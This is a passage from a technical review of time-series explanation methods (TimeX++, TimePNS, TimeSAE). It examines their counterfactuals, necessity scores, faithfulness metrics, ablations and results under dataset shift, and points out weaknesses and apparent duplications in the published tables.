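Values outside the mask stay as recorded. During training, the method also adds variation based on a random series from the target class and penalizes any of this variation outside the mask.

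The next table compares TimeX++ with CoMTE and CONFETTI, a search that balances several objectives. Each method had to reach a specified target class.

| Dataset | Method | Reached target class | Share of values changed | Average change over all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | CoMTE | 0.990 | 0.443 | 0.081 |
| | CONFETTI | 0.910 | 0.246 | 0.039 |
| | TimeX++ | 0.983 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
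| ECG | CoMTE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.275 |
| | CONFETTI | 0.977 | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| | TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.084 | 0.251 |
| Epilepsy | CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.633 |
| | CONFETTI | 0.798 | 0.334 | 0.212 |
| | TimeX++ | 0.946 | 0.139 | 0.255 |

On ECG and Epilepsy, TimeX++ changes far fewer values than the other two, but by large amounts. Its average change on ECG is 0.251 over the whole series, but only about 8 percent of the values change, so each moves by about 3 units. CoMTE replaces the entire heartbeat and moves each value by only 0.275. A narrow mask therefore doesn't guarantee a natural-looking change. The paper's tests of realism cover only the series from the attribution half.

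As evidence that its counterfactuals are not adversarial noise, the paper reports that more than 80 percent still reached the target class on FreqShapes and LowVar after noise was added at half of the time steps. But this test favours large changes, because a counterfactual far past the classifier's decision boundary can tolerate more noise, whether it got there through a meaningful change or a strong adversarial one. On FreqShapes, the classifier gives TimeX++'s counterfactuals an average probability of 0.964 for the target class, compared with 0.512 for CONFETTI's, which stop just past the boundary.

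The paper also presents the counterfactual as a causal check on the attribution, on the grounds that if changing the marked values flips the label, the mask must cover what the prediction depends on. However, the published procedure trains one mode at a time, so the counterfactual mode learns its own mask, aimed at the target class and with a keep probability of $r=0.1$ instead of 0.5. A successful counterfactual shows that changes within this second mask can flip the label, but it doesn't test the mask that the user receives as an attribution. To test that mask, one could hold it fixed, allow changes only inside it, and compare the flip rate with that of random masks of the same size.

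### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, use counterfactuals to improve the attribution itself. Their method, TimePNS, starts from Judea Pearl's definitions of necessary and sufficient causes. For a mask $M$, let $K$ be the event that the prediction stays the same when only the marked part remains, and let $R$ be the event that it changes when the marked part is replaced. Replacement values are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the usual mean and spread for that step and channel, so both events have probabilities:

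$$\mathrm{PS}(M)=P(K\mid R),\qquad \mathrm{PN}(M)=P(R\mid K),\qquad \mathrm{PNS}(M)=P(K\text{ and }R).$$

PS is the probability of sufficiency, PN is the probability of necessity, and PNS is the probability of both. Suppose that in 100 draws $K$ happens 80 times, $R$ happens 60 times, and both happen together 50 times. Then PS is 50/60, or 0.83, PN is 50/80, or 0.63, and PNS is 50/100, or 0.5.

For the two-bump classifiers with zeros as replacement values, every outcome is certain:

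| Mask | Rule | PS | PN | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bump | OR | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| One bump | AND | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Both bumps | either | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PNS thus rejects the incomplete mask that a sufficiency test accepts under OR. It needs a size penalty, because a mask over the whole series also scores 1 here. Like the removal test, it can fail when a class is defined by the absence of a pattern, because there may be no mask that counts as necessary.

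### Changing one hidden factor

Optimizing PNS directly would take too much computation, so TimePNS trains in two stages. Stage I learns a mask that preserves the prediction, and it penalizes the mask's size and jumps in the same way as TimeX++. It also learns a model of how the series arises, which Stage II uses to generate counterfactuals.

This model describes the series at each time $t$ through a few hidden factors. Factor $i$ depends on earlier factors, on other factors at the same time and on its own random noise:

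$$z_{t,i}=f_i(\text{earlier factors},\ \text{factors at time }t,\ \epsilon_{t,i}).$$

Ma and colleagues argue that replacing raw values disturbs several such factors at once and produces unrealistic series. TimePNS instead changes one factor at one time and works out how the others would respond. It learns functions $r_i$ that recover the noise $\epsilon_{t,i}$ from the factors. It then sets one factor to a reference value, holds the recovered noise of all the others fixed, and adjusts the factors that depend on the changed one:

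$$\Delta z_{s,i}=-\frac{\sum_{\ell}\sum_j J^{(\ell)}_{i,j}\,\Delta z_{s-\ell,j}+\sum_{j<i}J^{(0)}_{i,j}\,\Delta z_{s,j}}{J^{(0)}_{i,i}}.$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in a factor, and $J^{(\ell)}_{i,j}$ is the derivative of $r_i$ with respect to the value factor $j$ had $\ell$ steps earlier. With a single factor that follows $z_t=0.8z_{t-1}+\epsilon_t$, the noise is $z_t-0.8z_{t-1}$, so the derivatives are $J^{(0)}=1$ and $J^{(1)}=-0.8$. Lowering the factor by 1 then lowers it by 0.8 one step later and by 0.64 two steps later. The rule is exact for linear relationships like this one, but for others it is an approximation that tends to get worse as the change gets larger.

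A decoder turns the altered factors back into a series $x^{\mathrm{cf}}$, and the classifier evaluates it. The necessity score of factor $k$ at time $\tau$ is the drop in the probability of the original prediction:

$$\Delta p_{\tau,k}=\max\big(0,\ F_{\hat y}(x)-F_{\hat y}(x^{\mathrm{cf}(\tau,k)})\big).$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6.

### From necessity scores to a mask

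Stage II trains a gate, a small network that multiplies each factor at each time by a number between 0 and 1. One loss term requires the series decoded from the gated factors to keep the original prediction. The other compares the gate's values over time with the necessity scores, so that the gate lets more through where a change would hurt the prediction more. The mask generator uses the gated factors as an extra input to refine its mask. TimePNS applies this refinement only when the Stage I mask already preserves the prediction.

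The necessity scores influence the mask indirectly. Neither gate loss tests whether removing the marked values changes the prediction, so a low loss doesn't show that the mask itself is necessary. The comparison over time subtracts each factor's average and measures similarity in shape, so scores that peak at 0.01 can guide the gate almost as strongly as scores that peak at 0.9. Scores that stay constant over time give no guidance. For example, the frequency of a sine wave that runs through the whole series might be equally necessary at every moment, and the gate would learn nothing from it.

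### Results

Ma and colleagues compared the masks with the planted patterns on SeqComb-MV:

| Method | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.833 | 0.387 |
| TimeX++ | 0.666 | 0.877 | 0.333 |
| TimePNS | 0.746 | 0.919 | 0.316 |

TimePNS has the highest AUPRC and AUP but the lowest AUR of the three. The differences in AUP and AUR may partly reflect how each method scales its scores, but the increase in AUPRC from 0.688 to 0.746 reflects better ranking of the planted values. TimePNS also has the highest AUPRC on FreqShapes (0.857, against 0.832 for TimeX) and LowVar (0.919, against 0.896 for TimeX++).

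TimePNS's lead over TimeX++ is doubtful. TimeX++'s own published scores are 0.759 on SeqComb-MV, 0.891 on FreqShapes and 0.947 on LowVar, all higher than those of TimePNS.

Ma and colleagues describe the planted regions as both sufficient and necessary, but on SeqComb-MV, whether each region is necessary depends on the class. In class 3, which has one rising and one falling stretch, removing either should change the label. In classes 1 and 2, one of the two matching stretches can be enough to identify the class. If TimePNS favours stretches that are necessary on their own, its advantage should be larger in class 3, and its lower recall might come mainly from classes 1 and 2. Scores for each class would test this.

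Ma and colleagues also used keep-only and remove-only tests on Epilepsy and two other real datasets, which have no planted patterns. TimePNS had the best results on both tests for all three. Comparing Stage I with the full method is more informative because it isolates the effect of Stage II. Adding Stage II improved the keep-only results on all three datasets and also made removing the marked values more damaging. This suggests that Stage II helps, but it also adds training and inputs, so repeating it with shuffled necessity scores would show how much of the gain comes from the counterfactuals.

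In another experiment, Ma and colleagues tested only the values on which two methods disagreed. They took the top 25 percent of values from TimePNS and the top 25 percent from either TimeX or TimeX++. They then replaced the values that only one method had selected and measured how much the probability of the true class changed. In five of six comparisons on confidently classified series, the values unique to TimePNS more often had the larger effect.

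For one Epilepsy series, TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each marked half of it, and each marked half was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the half marked by TimeX lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The half that TimeX left unmarked also contained enough evidence to support the prediction. A necessity test should catch this kind of omission, but one example can't show how often it happens.

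### Redundant evidence and borrowed importance

TimePNS can still miss redundant evidence because it changes one factor at a time. If each bump in the toy series has its own independent factor, its necessity score is the same as its occlusion score, which is 1 under AND and 0 under OR. Under OR, the scores therefore provide no useful guidance for the gate, and the explanation relies on the evidence found in Stage I, which may be only one bump.

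The error comes from estimating a set's necessity by changing its members one at a time. The formal PNS avoids this because it removes everything in the mask together. Changing pairs of factors would show that the two bumps can replace each other, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 with 10 segments to 19,900 with 200 separate time steps. Ma and colleagues already list the computation needed for repeated interventions as a limitation.

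The disagreement test has the same weakness. If two methods both mark the first bump but only one also marks the second, replacing the second bump leaves the output at 1 under OR, so the method with the complete explanation gets no credit for marking it.

Passing changes on to later factors causes a different error. Suppose a classifier uses only the T wave, and the causal model has learned that the height of the main spike affects the T wave. Lowering the spike then also lowers the T wave, which changes the prediction, so the spike gets a high necessity score even though the classifier doesn't use it. The score correctly describes how the prediction would change if the heart had behaved differently, but faithfulness concerns what the classifier uses. Testing this requires restoring the T wave while keeping the spike low, even if the resulting heartbeat is less realistic.

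The tests of necessity don't use these realistic changes. Ma and colleagues object to replacing raw values, but their disagreement test replaces them with Gaussian noise estimated from the training data. Stage I already trains the mask to preserve the original classifier's prediction when the same kind of noise replaces the values the mask leaves out. Unlike TimeX, which uses a surrogate, and TimeX++, which uses a generator, TimePNS is trained directly on the original classifier's responses to noise-filled series. Its mask may therefore keep values whose replacement disrupts the prediction, whether or not they contain evidence, and the test would give it a better score for doing so. A more independent test would replace the disputed values with segments from real series of several classes.

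The main experiments also explain only Transformer classifiers. Whether evidence is redundant depends on the trained network as well as the data. TimePNS would tend to work better on a network that needs both rising stretches of a SeqComb-MV series than on a network that needs just one of them, so results on a single architecture can't show how often TimePNS's necessity scores find all the evidence.

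## How much does TimeSAE gain from concepts and counterfactual training?

TimePNS uses counterfactuals to improve a mask over time steps, while *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., ICML 2026) uses them to train a concept-based explainer. TimeSAE rewrites a series as a short list of active concepts, changes some of them, and records how the classifier responds.

Oublal and colleagues call an explanation faithful if one can predict the classifier's output from it. This requirement, which is close to sufficiency, is weak because a concept that only encoded the label would meet it. Whether TimeSAE's concepts reflect what the classifier uses therefore depends on how the method learns them.

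### A dictionary learned from the series

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a long list of mostly zero numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the nonzero ones. Researchers usually train one on a network's internal activations, hoping that each number will correspond to a property the network represents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls this a core technique for interpreting language models. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra applied it to a time-series forecaster with 710 million parameters and switched off 392 learned features one at a time, which made the forecasts worse in every case. An unrelated system, also called *TimeSAE*, works on a forecaster's activations as well.

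Oublal and colleagues train their autoencoder on the series itself, since a black-box classifier doesn't expose its activations. The dictionary therefore primarily describes the data. It may need a concept for the height of the T wave to reconstruct a heartbeat, even if the classifier doesn't use the T wave.

In simplified form, the encoder and decoder compute

$$c=\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\phi(Wx+b),\qquad \tilde x=g(c).$$

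Each row of $W$ is a pattern to compare with the series $x$, $b$ shifts the results, $c$ lists each concept's strength, and $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction. The dictionary has 1.4 to 1.7 times as many concepts as the series has values. The ECGs in this study have 140 values, so a factor of 1.5 gives 210 concepts. The real encoder replaces the single multiplication with a temporal convolutional network, which combines neighbouring time steps over several layers.

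JumpReLU sets a concept's strength to zero if it is below a threshold $\phi$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0 and a strength of 0.6 stays at 0.6. Subtracting 0.5 from both strengths would also remove the weaker concept, but it would shrink the stronger one to 0.1. Each concept has its own learned threshold, so the number of active concepts can vary between series. Oublal and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed number of the strongest concepts, but many concepts then stopped activating during training.

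The decoder adds up contributions from single concepts, adjacent pairs, adjacent triples and so on:

$$g(c)=\psi_0+\sum_j\psi_1(c_j)+\sum_j\psi_2(c_j,c_{j+1})+\dots+\psi_d(c).$$

Every contribution has a mask that shows which steps and channels it affects, so a user can see where a concept appears in the series. But the pair terms cover only concepts that are adjacent in the concept list, which has no natural order, so the height and width of a spike share a term only if they happen to be listed next to each other. The last term depends on all the concepts, so it could produce the whole series by itself and leave the separate terms empty.

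Oublal and colleagues compare the mask of this last term with those of Dynamask and TimeX. The term's mask shows where the concepts affect the reconstruction, but the classifier may rely on other parts of the series.

The concepts have no names at first. To name them, a user collects series with and without a known property and trains a small model to distinguish the two groups using their concept strengths. If the model succeeds, that shows only that the dictionary encodes the property.

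### What each loss contributes

The training minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{SAE}}+L_{\text{label}}+\alpha L_{\text{cc}}+\lambda L_{\text{cf}}.$$

The first term covers reconstruction and sparsity:

$$L_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert x-g(c)\rVert_2^2+\eta\lVert c\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_0$ is the number of active concepts. Raising $\eta$ gives shorter explanations and cruder reconstructions.

A reconstruction can be close to the series and still lose what the classifier needs. A short burst of noise adds little to the squared error, so the autoencoder might smooth it away. The label-fidelity loss discourages this by comparing the classifier's outputs for the series and its reconstruction:

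$$L_{\text{label}}=\lVert F(x)-F(g(c))\rVert_2^2.$$

If smoothing away the burst lowers the probability of "abnormal" from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss is $2\times0.4^2=0.32$, because the probability of "normal" rises by the same amount.

The consistency loss prepares the autoencoder for combinations of concepts that no training series contained. It mixes concepts from different series into a new list $c'$, decodes the list, encodes the result with the encoder $E$, and checks whether the same list comes back:

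$$L_{\text{cc}}=\mathbb{E}_{c'}\lVert E(g(c'))-c'\rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose the new list has strengths of 0.8 and 1.2, and the encoder returns 0.7 and 1.0. The loss is then $0.1^2+0.2^2=0.05$. Computing this loss doesn't involve the classifier, so a recombined series can have a low loss and still be off-distribution for the classifier.

The counterfactual loss compares interventions, which are changes to a particular concept. It is lower when the same intervention leads to similar outputs on different series and other interventions lead to different outputs:

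$$L_{\text{cf}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(F(\tilde x_k),F(\tilde x'_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(s(F(\tilde x_k),F(\tilde x_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\tilde x_k$ and $\tilde x'_k$ are two different series after intervention $k$, and $\tilde x_j$ is a series after an intervention with a smaller Causal Concept Effect (the average change in output, introduced earlier). The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

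Suppose that widening the main spike in two heartbeats gives "normal" and "abnormal" probabilities of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8), and changing the T wave gives (0.8, 0.2). With $\tau=0.5$ and the matching pair included in the sum, as is standard, the loss is 0.24. If changing the T wave had also given (0.2, 0.8), the loss would be 0.69.

This loss is only loosely related to the size of an effect, because it compares outputs rather than changes in output. For example, an intervention that lowers "abnormal" from 0.9 to 0.5 in one heartbeat and from 0.5 to 0.1 in another has the same effect on both, but the resulting outputs have a similarity of only 0.78, compared with 0.99 for the matching pair above. The loss therefore treats the intervention as inconsistent.

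Redundant evidence is a problem here too. Under the OR rule, switching off either bump alone has no effect, so the loss provides no training signal for them unless one concept happens to cover both.

For a model that outputs one number, the loss as published gives no signal for training the decoder. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise, so small changes to the decoder don't alter the loss. This applies to EliteLJ, a dataset that Oublal and colleagues built from videos of 386 long jumps, where the model predicts the length of the jump.

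### Derivatives from a model behind an API

Oublal and colleagues write that TimeSAE needs only to submit inputs and read outputs. They apply it to TimeGPT, a forecasting model that they could reach only through an API, a service that accepts a series and returns a forecast. Their procedure for creating counterfactuals, however, requires more than that. It selects a few concepts and repeatedly adjusts them by

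$$\Delta c_k\leftarrow\Delta c_k-w\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\Delta c_k}\big|F(g(c+\Delta c))-y^{\text{cf}}\big|,$$

where $y^{\text{cf}}$ is the target output and $w$ is the step size. The derivative passes through the explained model, and so does that of the label-fidelity loss. An API that returns only forecasts supplies neither, and the appendix doesn't explain how the team obtained them for TimeGPT.

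One could estimate the derivatives by changing each value slightly and querying the model again. For an ECG of 140 values, this takes 141 queries per series for each update. To explain a Transformer on ECG, Oublal and colleagues used 2,000 training series and 200 passes through the data. With those settings, the label-fidelity loss alone would need about 56 million queries. Training a copy of the model would take fewer queries, but the explanation would then describe the copy. The published version of TimeSAE, like TimeX++, therefore needs the model's derivatives as well as its outputs.

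### What the order-faithfulness theorem guarantees

Oublal and colleagues prove that TimeSAE ranks interventions correctly, a property they call order-faithfulness, if its total error is less than half the difference between the true effects.

Suppose widening the spike truly raises the probability of "abnormal" by 0.30 and changing the T wave raises it by 0.20. Half the difference between the two effects is 0.05.

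| Largest error in each effect | Lowest estimate for the spike | Highest estimate for the T wave | Is the order safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.24 | yes |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.26 | no |

The argument would work for any method that estimates effects, since it uses only the size of the errors. It doesn't show that training a sparse autoencoder makes the errors this small. None of the losses measures these errors, because that would require the true counterfactual, which for an ECG would be a recording of the same heartbeat with only one property changed.

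FreqShapes is synthetic, so the true counterfactuals are available. Oublal and colleagues directly changed its planted factors, such as the direction of the spikes and the interval between them, and recorded how the classifier responded. They then made the corresponding changes through TimeSAE's concepts. The total error was 0.066, so the theorem guarantees the correct order of two interventions only if their true effects differ by more than twice that, or 0.132.

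The rank correlation between true and estimated effects was 0.94. With ten interventions, swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list would give the same value. This correlation is the best evidence for TimeSAE's faithfulness, because the true effects come from the classifier's own responses to properly generated series. However, the comparison also included changes to the noise, which Oublal and colleagues expected to have the smallest effect. Separating noise from the factors that define the classes is easier than ranking several properties that all matter.

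### Faithfulness scores on five datasets

To score an explanation, Oublal and colleagues switch off the concepts it marks as relevant, decode the remaining list $c^-$ and measure how far the output has moved:

$$S(x)=\lVert F(x)-F(g(c^-))\rVert_2^2.$$

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. The next table covers two classification tasks, ECG and PAM, and three in which the model predicts a number or a series of numbers. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly oil temperatures and loads from electrical transformers. StartGrad is a recent method for fitting masks.

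| Method | ECG | PAM | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | EliteLJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| TimeX | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| TimeX++ | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| TIMING | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| StartGrad | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.90 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| CounTS | 1.86 | 2.05 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| TimeSAE | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.86 |

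TimeSAE leads clearly on the two forecasting datasets. On the classification tasks, it ranks first on PAM and second to CounTS on ECG, but both gaps are about as large as the standard deviation across ten runs (0.07 to 0.08). CounTS explains only its own predictions, so its scores may be for a different classifier from the one TimeSAE explains.

### Problems with the score

The PAM results can't be squared distances between probability vectors, because TimeSAE and CounTS both average more than 2. The maximum is 2, reached when two predictions give probability 1 to different classes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ECG scores are possible but hard to believe. With two classes, an average of 1.86 would mean that removing the marked evidence typically lowers the predicted class's probability by about 0.96.

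The scores may instead use logits, the unbounded numbers that a network converts into probabilities. Their scale would then be arbitrary, because doubling every logit multiplies the score by four without changing the predicted labels. One could still compare methods on the same classifier, but the size of a score would have no meaning by itself.

Poor reconstruction also raises the score. Suppose the classifier's probability of "abnormal" is 0.9 for a heartbeat, 0.7 for its reconstruction, and 0.5 for the version without the marked concepts. The score is $2\times0.4^2=0.32$, but the effect of the concepts measured from the reconstruction is only $2\times0.2^2=0.08$. Even with no concepts switched off, the score would be 0.08. Measuring the change from $F(g(c))$ instead of $F(x)$ would remove this error.

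Some evidence suggests that reconstruction error doesn't drive the published differences. Oublal and colleagues tried six autoencoder designs on ETTh1. The design with the largest reconstruction error (0.039) had the lowest faithfulness score (1.38), while the standard design had an error of 0.016 and a score of 2.12. They also found that the score rose as the counterfactual error fell, with a rank correlation of −0.981. However, better autoencoders may do better on everything, so this correlation doesn't show that the score measures faithfulness.

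A bigger problem is that TimeSAE's own decoder performs the removal. The counterfactual loss trains this decoder to produce series that move the classifier's output in distinctive ways. The decoder could do that by adding a faint pattern that the classifier is unusually sensitive to, like the adversarial noise in the previous section. Switching off the concept would then change the output a lot, even if the original series contained no such pattern.

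The other methods in the table were not all trained this way, and most have no concepts to switch off. Oublal and colleagues don't explain how they scored Integrated Gradients, for example. If they replaced time steps for some methods and decoded concepts for others, the table compares both explanations and ways of removing evidence.

Other studies use safeguards that would help here. Menadjiev and colleagues use their own generator to remove regions for every method. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts, has a control that TimeSAE's score lacks. It counts a removal as a success only if it changes the forecast by a minimum amount and clearly more than removing random or bottom-ranked steps does. On four datasets, random explanations passed this test 7 to 17 percent of the time, while Integrated Gradients passed 49 to 84 percent of the time.

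*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* reports comprehensiveness, the ordinary remove-only test, for its own sparse autoencoder and competing methods. On MIMIC-III, removing the top-ranked 10 percent lowered the output by 0.066 with its explanations, 0.037 with Integrated Gradients and 0.000 with a random ranking. These numbers are much smaller than TimeSAE's, but their meaning is clear.

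Scores for sparse autoencoders can look reasonable and still fail. Chanin audited six scores that researchers use for language models. Two of the six, like TimeSAE's score, switch off learned features and measure the effect. One of those two fell with more training of the autoencoders. The other, when many features were switched off, was lower for autoencoders that had recovered more of the true features in synthetic data. Nobody has audited TimeSAE's score this way.

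### Overlap scores that move in step

Oublal and colleagues also report AUPRC, which measures overlap with a reference answer. For a Transformer on ECG, TimeSAE scored 0.950, TimeX++ 0.925 and CounTS 0.916. The reference for ECG is the QRS complex, so these scores measure plausibility. TimeSAE's lead over TimeX++ is also smaller than TimeX++'s standard deviation of 0.037.

The results for PAM have a strange relationship to those for ECG:

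| Method | ECG | ECG × 1.05 | PAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.788 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Dynamask | 0.310 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| TimeX | 0.533 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| TimeX++ | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| CounTS | 0.916 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TimeSAE | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Every PAM score and all eight PAM standard deviations are 1.05 times the matching ECG values, to three decimal places, including for the two methods not shown here. The ETTh2 scores are 0.88 times the ECG scores, to within 0.001. Separate measurements on heartbeats, body sensors and oil temperatures would almost never have such constant ratios. Some of these columns seem to come from a calculation rather than an experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence for TimeSAE until someone reproduces them.

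It is also unclear what the reference answer is outside the synthetic data and ECG. PAM, for example, has no planted patterns. Oublal and colleagues write that a feature is relevant if it causes the predicted label to change, but this would make the reference a form of occlusion and would miss redundant evidence. The definition also doesn't apply to forecasts of oil temperature, which have no predicted label.

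### Removing one loss at a time

The ablation, which trains TimeSAE without one of its losses, is the most direct test of what counterfactual training adds.

| Loss removed | Change in faithfulness score | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −9.9% | −13.9% |
| Consistency | −24.1% | −6.2% |
| Label fidelity | −38.2% | −28.3% |

Label fidelity matters most on both measures, which is reassuring because this loss ties the reconstruction to the classifier. The result also suggests again that reconstruction error isn't inflating the score much. Removing the loss should make the classifier respond less accurately to reconstructions. If that error were inflating the score, the score would have risen, but it fell.

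The counterfactual loss contributes the least to the faithfulness score, although Oublal and colleagues added it to make explanations faithful. The consistency loss contributes more than twice as much without querying the classifier. This may be because it keeps concepts separate, so switching one off removes its whole pattern. It may also change how the decoder behaves on unusual lists of concepts, which would affect the score whether or not the explanation had improved.

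The design of the network matters about as much as the losses. On ETTh1, replacing the temporal convolutional network with a plain network that has no built-in temporal structure lowered the score by 35 percent, from 2.12 to 1.38. Removing only the blocks that reweight the network's internal channels lowered it by 7 percent, to 1.98, which is close to the effect of removing the counterfactual loss.

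We can't be sure which dataset the loss ablation used. The caption lists FreqShapes, but the full model's AUPRC of 0.741 and faithfulness score of 2.12 are identical to the ETTh1 results in another table, and the July 2026 version still contains this duplication. If the caption is wrong, the ablation is about forecasting oil temperatures and doesn't involve a classifier. If the numbers are wrong, the percentages may be too. The same version also gives two different AUPRCs for TimeX on ETTh1, 0.702 and 0.416.

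No ablation isolates the benefit of concepts, because every version in the table uses them. The competing methods differ from TimeSAE in their losses and networks as well as in their units of explanation. A fair comparison would keep the same network and losses, replace the learned concepts with fixed segments of the series, and score both versions with a removal procedure that neither had trained on. Without it, TimeSAE's lead over mask-based methods could come from its concepts, its training or the removal procedure used in scoring.

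## Do the gains carry over to other datasets and classifiers?

A hospital that buys new recording equipment needs to know whether the trained explainer for its ECG classifier works on the new recordings without retraining. A laboratory with vibration data would retrain the explainer anyway, so it needs to know whether the method that performed best on ECGs also performs best on vibrations. A team with a recurrent network needs to know whether a method's advantage on a Transformer also holds on their classifier.

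A method can succeed at one of these claims and fail at another. In the third case, the method only has to keep its lead over other methods. The explanations themselves should change if they are faithful, because a different network may use different evidence.

### Using a trained explainer on new data

Oublal and colleagues trained TimeSAE and its competitors on one dataset and scored them on another. ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1 contain readings from electrical transformers, taken more frequently in ETTm1 than in the other two. PAMAP2 and OPPORTUNITY contain body-sensor recordings for recognizing activities. The table gives AUPRC, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.05.

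| Trained on → scored on | Integrated Gradients | TimeX++ | TimeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 → held-out part of ETTh1 | 0.418 | 0.719 | 0.741 |
| ETTh1 → ETTh2 | 0.388 | 0.628 | 0.641 |
| ETTh1 → ETTm1 | 0.371 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Weather → ETTh1 | 0.352 | 0.583 | 0.598 |
| PAMAP2 → OPPORTUNITY | 0.361 | 0.602 | 0.612 |
| EliteLJ, elite → intermediate jumpers | 0.411 | 0.659 | 0.671 |

TimeSAE stays ahead in all five shifts, which is some evidence of a small real lead, although three of the five involve the same family of transformer data. Oublal and colleagues also write that TimeSAE's scores deteriorate much less than those of other methods. Between ETTh1 and ETTh2, that is true only of their faithfulness score:

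| Method | Drop in AUPRC | Drop in faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| TimeX | 13.0% | 2.9% |
| TimeX++ | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| TimeSAE | 13.5% | 1.4% |

TimeSAE has the largest drop in AUPRC of the four. Its faithfulness score falls by 0.03 and TimeX++'s by 0.05, but the standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.07, so the difference may be noise.

Integrated Gradients is a useful control because it needs no training. Its AUPRC can fall only if something other than the explainer has changed, such as the data, the forecaster or the reference answer. Its AUPRC falls by 7.2 percent, so perhaps half of TimeSAE's drop is not caused by reusing a trained explainer.

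The same control suggests that the experiment changed more than the explainer's training data. Two rows report scores on ETTh1, one with the explainer trained on ETTh1 and the other with it trained on weather records. Integrated Gradients isn't trained, so it should score about the same in both if the forecaster and reference answer are the same. It scores 0.418 and 0.352, a gap larger than either standard deviation. The rows may use different parts of ETTh1, or the forecaster may have changed too. Oublal and colleagues don't name the forecaster or say which dataset they trained it on.

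This omission matters because a learned explainer describes one particular model, so the meaning of a good score on ETTh2 depends on which forecaster was used. If it was the one trained on ETTh1, the explainer still describes the right model, but ETTh2 may be off-distribution for that model. If it was a new one trained on ETTh2, the explainer describes a model whose responses were not used to train the explainer.

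It is also hard to measure from this table how much reuse lowers an explainer's score. The natural comparison is with an explainer trained on the new dataset. TimeSAE scored 0.836 in another experiment after training on ETTh2, and 0.641 here when reused, a drop of 23 percent. But Integrated Gradients, which needs no training, also dropped, from 0.694 on ETTh2 in that experiment to 0.388 in this one. The two experiments must differ in some other way, so we can't attribute the 23 percent drop to reuse.

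Most of these datasets also have no known mask. Oublal and colleagues define relevance by changes in the predicted label, but three of the five shifts involve forecasts and a fourth involves the length of a long jump. They also report AUPRC on four non-sequential tabular datasets, including census records and wine quality, which have no known mask either.

That leaves the shift from PAMAP2 to OPPORTUNITY as the only one between classification tasks. TimeSAE's lead there is 0.010, with standard deviations of about 0.035. Noise alone would typically produce a difference of 0.016, even after averaging over ten runs. TimeSAE's encoder also takes a fixed number of channels, and Oublal and colleagues don't explain how they matched the sensors in the two datasets. They describe EliteLJ as jumps from men's finals at major championships, so it is unclear who the intermediate long jumpers are.

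The TimeSAE paper attributes the method's robustness to the consistency loss but doesn't report results without this loss on any of the shifts. It reports a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 between the estimated and true effects of interventions under shift, compared with 0.90 on ETTh1. This would be good evidence, but the paper also says that true effects are unavailable under shift, so it's unclear what the estimates were correlated with.

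### Retraining the method on each dataset

An early comparison showed how much the ranking of attribution methods can vary with the data. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied twelve methods to a convolutional network on six datasets, using 100 test series from each. They started from a series of zeros and restored the original values, beginning with those the method ranked highest. Methods did better if less of the series had to be restored before 90 percent of predictions matched the originals.

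| Method | ECG5000 | FaceDetection | FordA | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 6% | 25% | 44% | 26% |
| Guided backpropagation | 13% | 2% | 33% | 11% |
| Shapley sampling | 10% | 68% | 65% | 9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 11% | 63% | 70% | 12% |

Shapley sampling needed the least data of the twelve methods on gestures. On FaceDetection, however, it needed more than two thirds of the data, while guided backpropagation, which uses a modified gradient, needed 2 percent. The FaceDetection result may be partly due to a weak classifier, which had a test F1 score of only 0.60. But the best method also differs between ECG5000, FordA and the gestures, where the classifier was much better. Mercier and colleagues concluded that the choice of method should depend on the use case.

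Baer and colleagues found that their rankings of explanation methods varied with the dataset and the network. They cite *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, by Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, which recommends an explainer for a given dataset rather than looking for one method that works best everywhere. They also cite *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, by Serramazza, Nguyen and Ifrim.

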